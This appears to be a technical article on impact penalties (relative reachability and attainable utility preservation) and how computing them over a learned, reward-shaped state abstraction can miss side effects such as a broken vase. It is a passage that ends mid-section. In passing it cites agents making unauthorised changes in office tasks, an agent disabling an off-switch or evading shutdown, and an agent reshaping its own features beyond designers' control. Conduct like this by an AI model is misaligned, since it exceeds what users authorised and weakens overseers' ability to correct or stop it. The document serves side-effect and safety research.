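# Impact penalties computed over an agent's learned state abstraction

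## Side effects, impact penalties and state abstractions

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward usually covers the task and little else. An impact penalty is a term the designer subtracts from the reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings in ways the task does not require. The two best-known penalties, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP), both compare the environment state the agent has brought about with a reference state, such as the one that would have followed had the agent done nothing.

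Researchers first tested RR and AUP in small grids, with agents that had access to the exact state. An agent that works from camera images lacks this access and compresses its observations into a learned internal description, so a penalty inside that agent compares descriptions. If the task reward shaped the description, a room with a broken vase may get the same description as a room with a whole one. Some researchers hold that no penalty can detect a harm missing from the description, while others expect serious harms to show up in any description good enough to act on.

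### The formal setting

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists its five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is weighted about a third as much as an immediate one.

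The value $V(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy. In impact penalties, the policy is nearly always the best one for the reward being considered, so $V$ and $Q$ measure the return the agent could achieve, whether or not it pursues that reward.

Impact penalties also need a way to represent the agent doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) assumes a no-op action, written $\varnothing$ here, that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

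### The side effects problem

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task does not require and its reward does not score. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the distinction between side effects and necessary changes with two examples. In the first, an agent rewarded only for getting from A to B quickly breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

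A designer could add a penalty for damaging vases, then one for lamps, then one for the carpet, but the list would never be complete. This difficulty is related to the frame problem in classical AI, which asks how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Hard constraints are not a solution either. Requiring the agent to always be able to return to its starting state protects the vase, but it also forbids making an omelette, however valuable the omelette is.

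Agents now in use have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted changes that the user had not authorised. The models made such changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, which a test of task completion alone would have passed. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked the user what they meant. On unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark can detect these changes because its designers listed exactly what the agent may alter in each task. Impact penalties are meant to limit side effects without such a list.

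### Penalties and baselines

In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline (the state used for comparison), $d$ is a measure of how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the price. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, fit most of the published proposals into this form.

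The formula penalizes all deviation without identifying which changes are side effects, so $\beta$ has to be set to deter side effects while still allowing the changes the task requires. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent goes around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the little time saved, but it still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. With a badly chosen $\beta$, the agent either breaks the vase or never makes the omelette.

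The literature mostly uses one of these baselines:

- **Starting state.** The comparison is with the world at the moment of deployment, so the agent also pays for changes that other people and natural processes bring about, and has a reason to prevent them.
- **Inaction.** The comparison is with the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start, which removes that fault but keeps charging the agent for the results of its own task, so that it may profit from undoing them once it has the reward.
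- **Stepwise inaction.** The comparison is with the world as it would be had the agent done nothing at the last step only, which charges for each change once and so removes the motive for undoing it, but overlooks harm that arrives later.

The usual fix for delayed harm is an inaction rollout, which simulates a run of no-ops from both the actual state and the baseline and compares what happens along the way. If the agent has just set a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase breaks in one run and not in the other, and the penalty falls on the action that put it there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a flaw in this method. In their example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the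 broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty and the agent leaves it open. They recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the episode instead, which is a return to plain inaction. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is not always harmless, since a no-op would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving on a highway.

The choice of baseline remains unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still adopts the stepwise inaction baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes penalties on deviation from a no-action baseline as the typical approach in the side-effects literature. The most important detail for agents with learned representations is that both inaction baselines are counterfactual. Nobody observes them, so a model has to predict them or the agent has to estimate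 their value from experience.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

RR starts from a measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach $y$ from $x$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If the agent is already at $y$, the result is 1. If the best route takes exactly three steps, it is $\gamma_r^3$. If there is no route, it is 0. Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ ignores distance, and $R$ becomes the highest probability with which any policy ever gets there.

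The obvious penalty would be $1 - R(s;s')$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Having broken one vase, the agent can break ninety-nine more for free. RR avoids this by asking about every state and averaging the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

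For example, suppose an agent can walk anywhere in a corridor of three squares and can break, but not mend, the two vases in it. The agent's three positions and the vases' four possible conditions make twelve states. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and both vases whole in the baseline, all twelve are reachable. If the agent breaks one vase, six states remain reachable and RR is 6/12, or 0.5. If it breaks both, three remain reachable and RR is 9/12, or 0.75. The simpler penalty is 1 in either case.

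AUP replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worried about a designer who writes the wrong reward, notices, and wants to correct it after the agent has already wrecked something the correct reward depends on. Nobody can tell the agent to protect its ability to pursue the correct reward, because nobody has written that reward down. They had it protect its ability to pursue many other rewards and hoped the correct one would benefit. These are the auxiliary rewards, functions that serve only to compute the penalty. With a set $\mathcal{R}$ of them, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

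$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

the average change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could do at each auxiliary reward. (The 2019 version takes the sum and divides it by a separate scaling term; the average is the later form.) The auxiliary rewards in the 2019 grids were random numbers assigned to states, thirty sets of them by default, though five proved enough. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the values of different goals rise and fall together: a broken vase is bad for every goal that involves the vase.

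The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that evades shutdown becomes far better able to pursue every auxiliary reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize the evasion.

RR and AUP look different on the page, but they share a structure, which Krakovna and colleagues write as

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big).$$

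Here $x$ runs over some sources of value, $V_x$ is how much of that value is attainable from a state, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty. RR already has this form. AUP can be rewritten in it if each auxiliary reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. Then $Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s) + \gamma V_i(s_a)$, where $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. Subtracting the same expression for the no-op cancels $R_i(s)$ and leaves $\gamma\,(V_i(s_a) - V_i(s_\varnothing))$, where $s_\varnothing$, the state that follows the no-op, is the stepwise inaction baseline.

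| | Sources of value | Attainable value from a state | Weight | What incurs a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | every state | reachability of that state | one over the number of states | losses only |
| AUP | every auxiliary reward | best return on that reward | one over the number of rewards (times γ in the Q form) | losses and gains |

RR is close to a special case of AUP in which each state has its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided the agent cannot return to the state later in the episode and collect the reward again. Entries from different columns can also be combined freely. For example, the 2025 altruism work mentioned above uses AUP's differences in action value but penalizes only decreases.

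### The gridworld comparison

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure in three grid environments, each built to expose a particular failure. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In Vase, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls, and fails if it then puts the vase back. In Box, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

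They scored behaviour from 0 (the failure) to 1 (the desired behaviour) and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. The outcomes for RR and AUP were as follows.

| Environment | Score with no penalty | Starting state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Vase | 0.98 | succeeds | fails in most versions | succeeds |
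| Box | 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The simple unreachability penalty scored 0 on Box with every baseline because it gives the same penalty wherever the agent pushes the box. RR and AUP with stepwise inaction succeeded in all three environments, as did undiscounted RR with plain inaction.

The no-penalty column shows that an ordinary agent already behaves well most of the time in Sushi and Vase, so these environments test whether a penalty introduces new misbehaviour. Only Box tests whether a penalty removes a side effect. The scores are best cases, because the experimenters tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty in each environment. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent.

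The experiment's assumptions about the agents' information matter more for what follows. The agents were tabular, meaning they kept a separate entry for every state, so they used no approximation and could not confuse two states. They estimated reachability and attainable value state by state from the transitions they had met. Both inaction baselines require the outcomes of the no-op, and the experimenters supplied a perfect simulator of the environment to provide them. The 2019 AUP experiments, in five similar grids, included one agent that learned its action values without a simulator. It failed the test in which the harm, a disabled off-switch, takes effect only after a delay. The comparison therefore shows that RR and AUP create sensible incentives when every state is distinct and every counterfactual is correct.

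Those conditions do not hold in larger environments. RR needs the reachability of every state from every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. The grids had dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to a larger game, SafeLife, and puts its number of states in the billions. A table of pairs for one billion states would have $10^{18}$ entries. Krakovna and colleagues conceded that exact RR is intractable beyond gridworlds and suggested computing it over a set of representative states. A person or a training procedure then has to decide which states can represent which others.

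### Abstractions, latent states and fibers

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines a state abstraction as a map $\phi$ from states to abstract states that may send several different states to the same abstract state. When a neural network learns this map from observations, the map is usually called an encoder. Its output is the latent state, the agent's internal and usually compressed description of its situation. The true state is the full condition of the environment, and real harm depends only on the true state.

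An encoder merges two true states if it gives them the same latent state. The set of all true states that share a latent state is a fiber, a term that *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) uses in its work on robot controllers. In the corridor with two vases, an encoder that keeps only the agent's position turns twelve true states into three latent ones. Each fiber holds four true states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An encoder that keeps the position and the number of broken vases yields nine latent states and merges only the two cases in which a single vase is broken. Any quantity computed from the latent state alone has the same value for every true state in a fiber.

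The sensors can merge states before the encoder runs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, distinguish information the sensors never captured from information the encoder dropped. If the vases are behind a closed door, the four cases produce the same camera image, and no encoder working from that image can tell them apart. But if the encoder drops vases that are visible in the image, a second encoder can recover them from the same image.

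An abstraction can merge some states without losing information the task needs. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls an abstraction exact if merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each latent state. Suppose the corridor agent earns its reward for reaching the far end and broken vases do not slow it down. The encoder that keeps only position is then exact, even though it discards all information about the vases.

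Reward-driven training tends to find abstractions of this kind. Echchahed and Castro distinguish representations influenced by task rewards from those learned from the environment's dynamics or its visual features. Here, a reward-shaped abstraction means an encoder trained to keep what predicts the task reward and free to drop the rest. (A related standard, value equivalence, requires only that a model give the same value updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and functions.) *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested an environment with four features, which varied in whether the agent could control them and whether they mattered to the reward. When an encoder was trained with a reward signal, a probe could read both reward-relevant features from its latent state with perfect accuracy, but did no better than chance on the two irrelevant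 ones. One of those irrelevant features was under the agent's control, like a vase in the corridor that the agent can change but the reward doesn't take into account.

The same holds for bisimulation, a more formal family of methods that merges states when their rewards and later behaviour match. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), a bisimulation representation may discard features that are relevant to control if the reward does not depend on them, and may then fail when the reward changes. This matters for AUP, which is designed for cases where the reward will change.

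### Where an abstraction enters a penalty

The phrase "an impact penalty over a learned abstraction" can describe several designs, because the encoder's output can replace the true state at more than one point in the calculation.

The abstraction can replace the states being compared. The penalty then takes $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(s')$ instead of $s$ and $s'$, and RR averages over latent states rather than true ones. The appeal is a smaller table of reachabilities, which in the corridor shrinks from 144 entries to nine.

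The abstraction can supply the auxiliary rewards. AUP needs a function that scores each state, and that function can take the latent state as input even if the rest of the calculation uses the full observation. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agent worked this way. Its single auxiliary reward was the output of an encoder that compressed each observation to one number, and a network trained afterwards estimated how much of that reward the agent could attain. In variants with larger latent states, the auxiliary rewards were random weighted sums of the latent coordinates. The goal-based penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 can also use the abstraction. It draws future tasks uniformly from all possible goal states, so if the goals are latent states, the encoder determines the set of future tasks. For RR, this choice is the same as the previous one, since the states are its sources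 of value.

The encoder can also be part of the model that computes reachability or attainable value. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the widely used Dreamer design, in which a learned model predicts rewards from the latent state and evaluates imagined sequences of actions entirely in latent space. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a reachability value function for robot safety on such a model's latent states. An impact penalty computed this way would take its values of $R$ or $Q_i$, as well as its no-op outcomes, from the latent model.

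In this last design, the latent state and the action may not be enough to determine what happens next. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which an abstraction merges two states that lead to different places under the same action. From the merged state, that action leads to a given successor with probability 1 or 0, depending on what the agent did a step earlier. A usable model then requires assigning weights to the members of the fiber and averaging over them, and different weights give models with different reachabilities.

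The distinction matters because fixing the problem at one point does not fix it at the others. A designer who cares about vases could write an auxiliary reward for keeping vases whole and evaluate it on the true state. But if a latent model that omits vases is used to estimate how much of that reward the agent could still collect, the estimate cannot depend on the vases' condition. Conversely, an accurate model of the full environment does not help if every auxiliary reward depends only on the agent's position.

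An encoder at any of these points need not be reward-shaped either. The one in SafeLife learned from frames the agent gathered by moving at random, before the agent had trained on the task. Dreamer's encoder learns to reconstruct observations as well as to predict reward. But a penalty computed wholly inside a world model trained only to predict the task reward would have the same reward-shaped encoder at all three points.

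## The case that a penalty cannot register what the abstraction has merged

If an agent computes its impact penalty entirely inside a learned model, the penalty depends on the true state only through the latent state. Two outcomes with the same latent state therefore get the same penalty, even if a vase is whole in one and broken in the other. This is true however well the agent is trained. But the argument doesn't establish whether a given encoder merges harmed and unharmed states, and it applies only to agents that compute the penalty this way.

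### The proof

Write $\phi$ for the abstraction and $Z$ for its set of latent states. Over latent states, RR becomes

$$d(z;z') = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{x \in Z}\max\big(R_Z(z';x) - R_Z(z;x),\, 0\big),$$

where $z$ is the latent state the agent has brought about, $z'$ is the latent baseline, and $R_Z$ is reachability according to the latent model. AUP becomes the average of $|Q_i(z,a) - Q_i(z,\varnothing)|$, where the auxiliary rewards and the model behind the action values also work on latent states alone.

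Suppose that $h$ is a harmed true state, $u$ is an unharmed one, and $\phi(h) = \phi(u) = z$. The RR formula uses $z$ for both states, so the agent gets the same penalty against any given baseline whichever one it brings about. For AUP, the model assigns an action taken from $z_0$ a value based on the latent state it leads to. That value is $Q_i(z_0,a) = R_i(z_0) + \gamma V_i(z)$ whether the action leads to $h$ or $u$. Subtracting the same no-op value in both cases gives the same penalty. Mootz and colleagues rely on the same property of fibers in their work on robot safety.

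An action that changes only features the abstraction merges therefore leads to the same latent state as the no-op. Every term in both formulas is then zero, so any harm the action does goes unpenalized. A robot whose encoder keeps only position could knock over a vase with its arm while standing still and receive no penalty at any $\beta$.

The argument still applies, though more narrowly, when the penalty depends on the whole history of latent states and actions, because two runs that agree on all of these incur the same penalty. Mootz and colleagues constructed a system in which a safe run and an increasingly dangerous one agree in this way, and the latent model makes no prediction errors on either.

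A cautious designer could treat a latent state as harmed if any true state in its fiber is harmed. Mootz and colleagues describe a safety certificate by Lutkus and colleagues (2025) that follows this rule, so it cannot certify any state whose fiber contains an unsafe one. With a position-only encoder, every position's fiber includes a state in which the vase is broken, so the rule would reject every position.

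### A worked example

A robot can be at A, B or C, and a vase stands in the passage between A and B. Using the passage breaks the vase, while going from A to B through C does not. The vase is either intact or broken, which makes six states. The robot starts at A with the vase intact and must reach B. Each step reduces the return by 0.1, and the reward for arriving is the same on both routes, so it can stay out of the comparison for now. Doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, and the baseline is stepwise inaction.

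While the vase is intact, all six states are reachable, because the robot can walk to any position through C and can break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, only three states are reachable. Undiscounted RR is therefore 3/6 = 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. With $\beta = 1$, the direct route totals −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 and the detour totals −0.2, so the robot takes the detour. Any $\beta$ above 0.2 gives the same choice.

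Now suppose the encoder keeps only position. The resulting abstraction passes the usual tests of a task model, since it predicts every move and every step cost exactly. It also satisfies bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes as a classic approach to building lossless abstractions. But it now has three latent states, and each is reachable from the others on either route. RR is therefore 0 for both routes and the totals are −0.1 and −0.2, so the robot goes through the vase.

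For AUP, this example uses a discount of 0.9 and two auxiliary rewards, "at B" and "vase intact", each of which is 1 in the current state when its condition holds. A reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The attainable value of "at B" is 10 at B and 9 at A or C, which are one step away. The attainable value of "vase intact" is 10 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken.

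On the direct route, the move from A to B changes the "at B" action value from 8.1 under the no-op to 9, a difference of 0.9. It changes the "vase intact" value from 10 to 1, a difference of 9, because the robot receives only the current step's reward. The average of the two differences is 4.95. On the detour, the move to C changes neither value, and the move from C to B changes only "at B", by 0.9, so the total after averaging is 0.45.

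A position-only encoder cannot represent "vase intact", so learning replaces that reward with an average. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) proves that Q-learning (a standard method for learning action values) on merged states converges to the solution of a different decision process, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The rewards and transitions of that process are averages over the merged states, weighted by how often the agent was in each while gathering data. Suppose episodes restart with an intact vase, and the vase is intact in 70% of the robot's experience at each position. The reward becomes 0.7 and its value 7 at every position, and no action changes that value. The penalty then comes only from the 0.9 for reaching B, which averages to 0.45 on either route.

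| | True states, direct | True states, detour | Position only, direct | Position only, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step costs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with RR, β = 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| AUP | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total with AUP, β = 1 | −5.05 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.65 |

The conclusion about AUP holds even if the 70% varies by position. If the vase is more often broken when the robot is at B, the averaged reward is lower at B, and a walk from B to C counts as a partial repair of the vase in the latent model. Even then, each step's AUP penalty in this example is 0.9 times the average absolute difference in value between the position the robot leaves and the one it enters. By the triangle inequality, the differences from A to C and from C to B cannot add up to less than the difference from A to B. So no set of auxiliary rewards over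 positions, however large, makes the detour's penalty smaller than the direct route's. The same reasoning applies to RR.

Adjusting $\beta$ does not help either. Lindner and colleagues report a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein, who wrote an early paper on low-impact AI, that the range of useful penalty strengths can be very small and hard to find safely. Let arrival at B be worth 1. When the penalty is computed on true states, the AUP robot makes the careful trip for any $\beta$ between about 0.02 and 1.8. With the position-only encoder, the useful range is empty, because the robot breaks the vase for every $\beta$ below 2 and stays at A for every $\beta$ above 2.

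### What the robot cannot observe and what the penalty leaves out

The example combines two failures. The robot cannot tell whether the vase is intact when it chooses a route, and the penalty does not change when the vase breaks. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) provides a framework that helps separate them. If two situations give a controller identical input, it must make the same choice in both, or choose with the same probabilities. Li and Shen compare the best controller that uses this input with the best one that has full information, and call the difference in average loss the information gap. Changing the training or architecture cannot close this gap unless the input also changes.

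Li and Shen measured the gap for a controller that reads two on/off features inside a small language model, SmolLM2, and decides whether the model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. In one pair of requests, a harmless one for help with a meeting and one for fabricated documents produced the same two features. According to human ratings, the best choices were to assist with the first and refuse the second, which gave an average loss of 0.05. The best single choice for both was to refuse, which gave a loss of 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after seeing the data. Over 96 test states, the gaps were 0.1166 and 0.1082 for two separately trained sets of features.

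The same accounting applies to the vase if we measure loss by RR on true states at $\beta = 1$ and assume the vase is already broken in half of the robot's starts. With full information, the robot takes the detour when the vase is whole (loss 0.2) and the passage when it is broken (loss 0.1), for an average of 0.15. A robot that knows only its position does best by always taking the detour, at 0.2, so the information gap is 0.05. But the latent penalty makes it always take the passage, at an average of 0.35. That is 0.2 more than with full information, and only a quarter of this excess comes from what the robot cannot observe. The rest comes from training it on a penalty that omits the vase. A position-only robot could have learned to take the detour if its penalty had been calculated with the vase included.

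Merging also does no damage when the merged states share a best choice. If the passage were locked and the robot had to take the detour anyway, it would not matter that the encoder dropped the vase. But checking merged states in pairs is not enough to show that they all share a best choice. Li and Shen give an example of three states in which every pair shares a best choice but no choice is best in all three. The best choices are ask or assist in the first state, ask or refuse in the second, and refuse or assist in the third.

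### Why reward-shaped training makes the merger likely

By definition, the task reward does not score side effects, so recording them does not directly help an encoder trained only to predict that reward. *Conservative Agency*, the paper by Turner and colleagues that introduced AUP, quotes Amodei and colleagues' observation that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". In the vase example, the reward is the same whether or not the vase is broken, so the encoder does not distinguish the two states, and the penalty meant to discourage breaking the vase cannot register the difference.

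The benchmarks build in the same condition. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game that AUP was later tested on, calls it essential that the patterns used to measure side effects not affect the agent's reward. Otherwise, a designer could train the agent to avoid the damage the test measures. A fair test of side effects therefore has to use features that an encoder does not directly need to predict reward.

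Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace side effects to the same mismatch, in which the agent's actions affect aspects of the environment that its model and objective leave out. Their example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because driving fast through puddles is optimal for travel time. They also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. An agent may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. An impact penalty such as RR is useful in that case because it can penalise the scratch without being told that scratches are bad, but only if the agent's representation includes the scratch.

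Some methods deliberately divide the latent state by relevance to reward. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) splits it into one component that fully determines the reward and another that contains no information about it, and uses an adversarial training term to keep reward information out of the second. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts latent features into four groups by whether the agent can control them and whether they help predict reward. The vase belongs with the controllable, reward-irrelevant features. CausalDreamer keeps that group, so a penalty over all four groups could still register the vase, but to the extent that the sorting works, a penalty over only the groups that predict reward could not. In the paper's analysis, the sorting kept a changed background out of the reward-relevant groups.

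The proof therefore shows only that if an encoder puts a harmed and an unharmed state in one fiber, and the penalty takes everything it uses from latent states, then the penalty is the same for both. It does not show that any particular trained encoder merges the two states. Reward-shaped training allows this merger but does not require it, and an encoder may keep the vase by accident, because it has spare capacity or because the vase helps predict something else. In the four-feature experiment described earlier, a probe recovered a controllable but reward-irrelevant feature no better than chance, which shows that the merger can happen in practice, though one small environment cannot show how often.

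An encoder still has to merge some states. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a semantically meaningful state description but warned against one that is too fine. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the details, so an agent penalized for all of those changes cannot do anything. Designers may not be able to decide which states the encoder merges, however. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designers would then lose control of how coarse the features are.

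### Merging changes the price of harms that remain visible

An encoder can also distort the penalty for a harm that it does record. RR averages over states, so the penalty for a change depends partly on how many latent states represent the world with the change and how many represent it without. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state in the average its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states more than others. A learned abstraction sets such weights implicitly, because each latent state counts equally whether the encoder maps one true state to it or a thousand.

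In the earlier example of the corridor with two vases, one encoder keeps the agent's position and the number of broken vases. It does not record which vase is broken, but it always distinguishes a broken vase from no damage. The table gives the undiscounted RR penalty for each breakage, with stepwise inaction as the baseline.

| States in the average | Breaking one vase | Then breaking the other | Total |
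|---|---|---|---|
| 12 true states | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 latent states, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 latent states, weighted by fiber size | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 latent states, position only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing the penalty over latent states instead of true states can lower it enough that the agent breaks a vase. Suppose avoiding the first vase reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The penalty over true states is 0.125, so the agent goes around. Over the nine latent states it is only 0.083, so the agent walks through the vase, even though its encoder records the breakage. A $\beta$ tuned for one encoder may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both keep every feature the designer cares about.

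Weighting each latent state by the size of its fiber restores the correct total penalty but puts the larger share on the second breakage instead of the first. When the agent breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the states with two whole vases or those with only the right one broken. The encoder represents the latter as "one broken", which is still reachable, so the penalty omits that part of the loss until the second vase breaks. No choice of weights can recover it at the first breakage while all three positions with one broken vase remain reachable.

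The same merger hides substitutions. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case with two vases and no positions, where one vase is broken in the baseline state and the other in the actual state. The RR penalty is 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the baseline state. An encoder that only counts broken vases maps both states to the same latent state, so the penalty is zero.

### Harm that shows up later

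In the worked example, the vase has no effect on anything after it breaks, but many harms do have later effects. Suppose the shards jam the robot's wheels, so that a robot that takes the passage can never leave B. The position-only encoder is then no longer exact, because what happens next at B depends on whether the vase is broken.

This does not automatically restore the penalty. If the robot was free to move in half of its experience at B, a model that averages over the fiber predicts that each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.5. In this model, a robot that keeps trying eventually gets out with probability 1, so the model treats a permanent jam as a delay. Undiscounted reachability ignores delays, so RR is still 0. With a reachability discount of 0.9, the delay reduces the reachability of C from B, from 0.9 to about 0.82. But the reduction applies to any robot that arrives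 at B, including the one that took the careful route.

After several failed attempts to move, the jammed robot has produced a different sequence of latent states from the free one. Mootz and colleagues distinguish states that share a fiber from states that are indistinguishable, meaning that they produce the same latent states at every later time. In their two-variable example, the encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, and $x_2$ influences $x_1$ with strength $c$. If $c$ is not zero, an observer can work out $x_2$ by dividing the unexplained part of $x_1$'s motion by $c$. When the influence is weak, that division magnifies any measurement noise. The result also depends on the agent's behavior, since two states remain indistinguishable if only an action it never takes would separate them, as when a robot stays at B permanently and so never detects the jam.

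Even a clear signal may come too late to affect the penalty. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty for the jam should apply when the robot enters the passage. By the time its failed moves reveal the problem, the robot is stuck whether it acts or not, so comparing the two gives no penalty. A rollout from the moment of the action could apply the penalty earlier, but only if the latent model predicts different futures for the two routes, which it cannot do from a single merged state at B. However, if the robot's reward depends on leaving B, the jam makes training favor an encoder that retains information about the vase.

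### Values fitted to observed returns

The proof assumes that the model computes an action's value from the latent state that follows it. An agent can instead estimate this value by averaging the returns it received after taking the action. The estimate may then reflect a harm that no latent state represents.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains this difference theoretically. When observations merge hidden states, averaging full observed returns (Monte Carlo estimation) yields an average of the true values of those states. One-step temporal-difference learning, which updates each value from the estimate at the next step, yields the values of a simplified model that treats the merged observations as complete states. The two estimates agree in every Markov decision process and almost always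 disagree in a broad class of environments with hidden states. An agent can therefore use the size of the disagreement as a sign that its representation has merged something that matters to the reward in question.

In the vase example, suppose a person or a separate sensor outside the encoder gives the "vase intact" reward according to the true state. Let $p$ be the share of the robot's experience at A in which the vase was whole, and suppose the robot leaves the vase alone after its first move. The average observed return is $p$ after entering the passage and $10p$ after doing nothing, a difference of $9p$. The AUP penalty for the direct route returns to the full 4.95 when $p = 1$ and is 2.7 when $p = 0.5$. At $\beta = 1$, the robot prefers the detour whenever $p$ is above roughly 2%. If the vase is whole equally often at every position, one-step learning through the merged states gives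 a difference of 0 for the same reward.

This robot still cannot respond to the vase's present condition. At A it assigns the passage the same penalty whether the vase is whole or already broken, so it takes the detour in both cases. It has learned that entering the passage tends to destroy something. A robot that knows only its position can learn this cautious habit, but only if an auxiliary reward depends on the vase's condition.

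The SafeLife agent of Turner and colleagues falls outside the proof for a simpler reason. Its encoder took down-sampled images of the game screen and supplied only the auxiliary reward, while the rest of the learning used the game's internal state. The network that estimated action values could therefore distinguish states that the encoder had merged. But it estimated how much of the encoder's output the agent could collect, so damage would affect the penalty only if it later changed that output. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent might have distant effects on the world that its auxiliary action values do not reflect, and that nobody had yet evaluated AUP where the agent observes only part of its environment.

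## The view that lost options show up in any workable representation

In the last section's proof, a harm is missed when two true states differ but the penalty is the same for both. Alexander Turner, lead author on the AUP papers, argued between 2018 and 2020 that differences between states were the wrong thing to measure. On this view, breaking something matters because of what somebody can no longer do afterwards, and a serious loss of this kind should show up in any model good enough to plan with. If so, an encoder could merge many states without making the penalty useless.

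### Impact as a change in what can be attained

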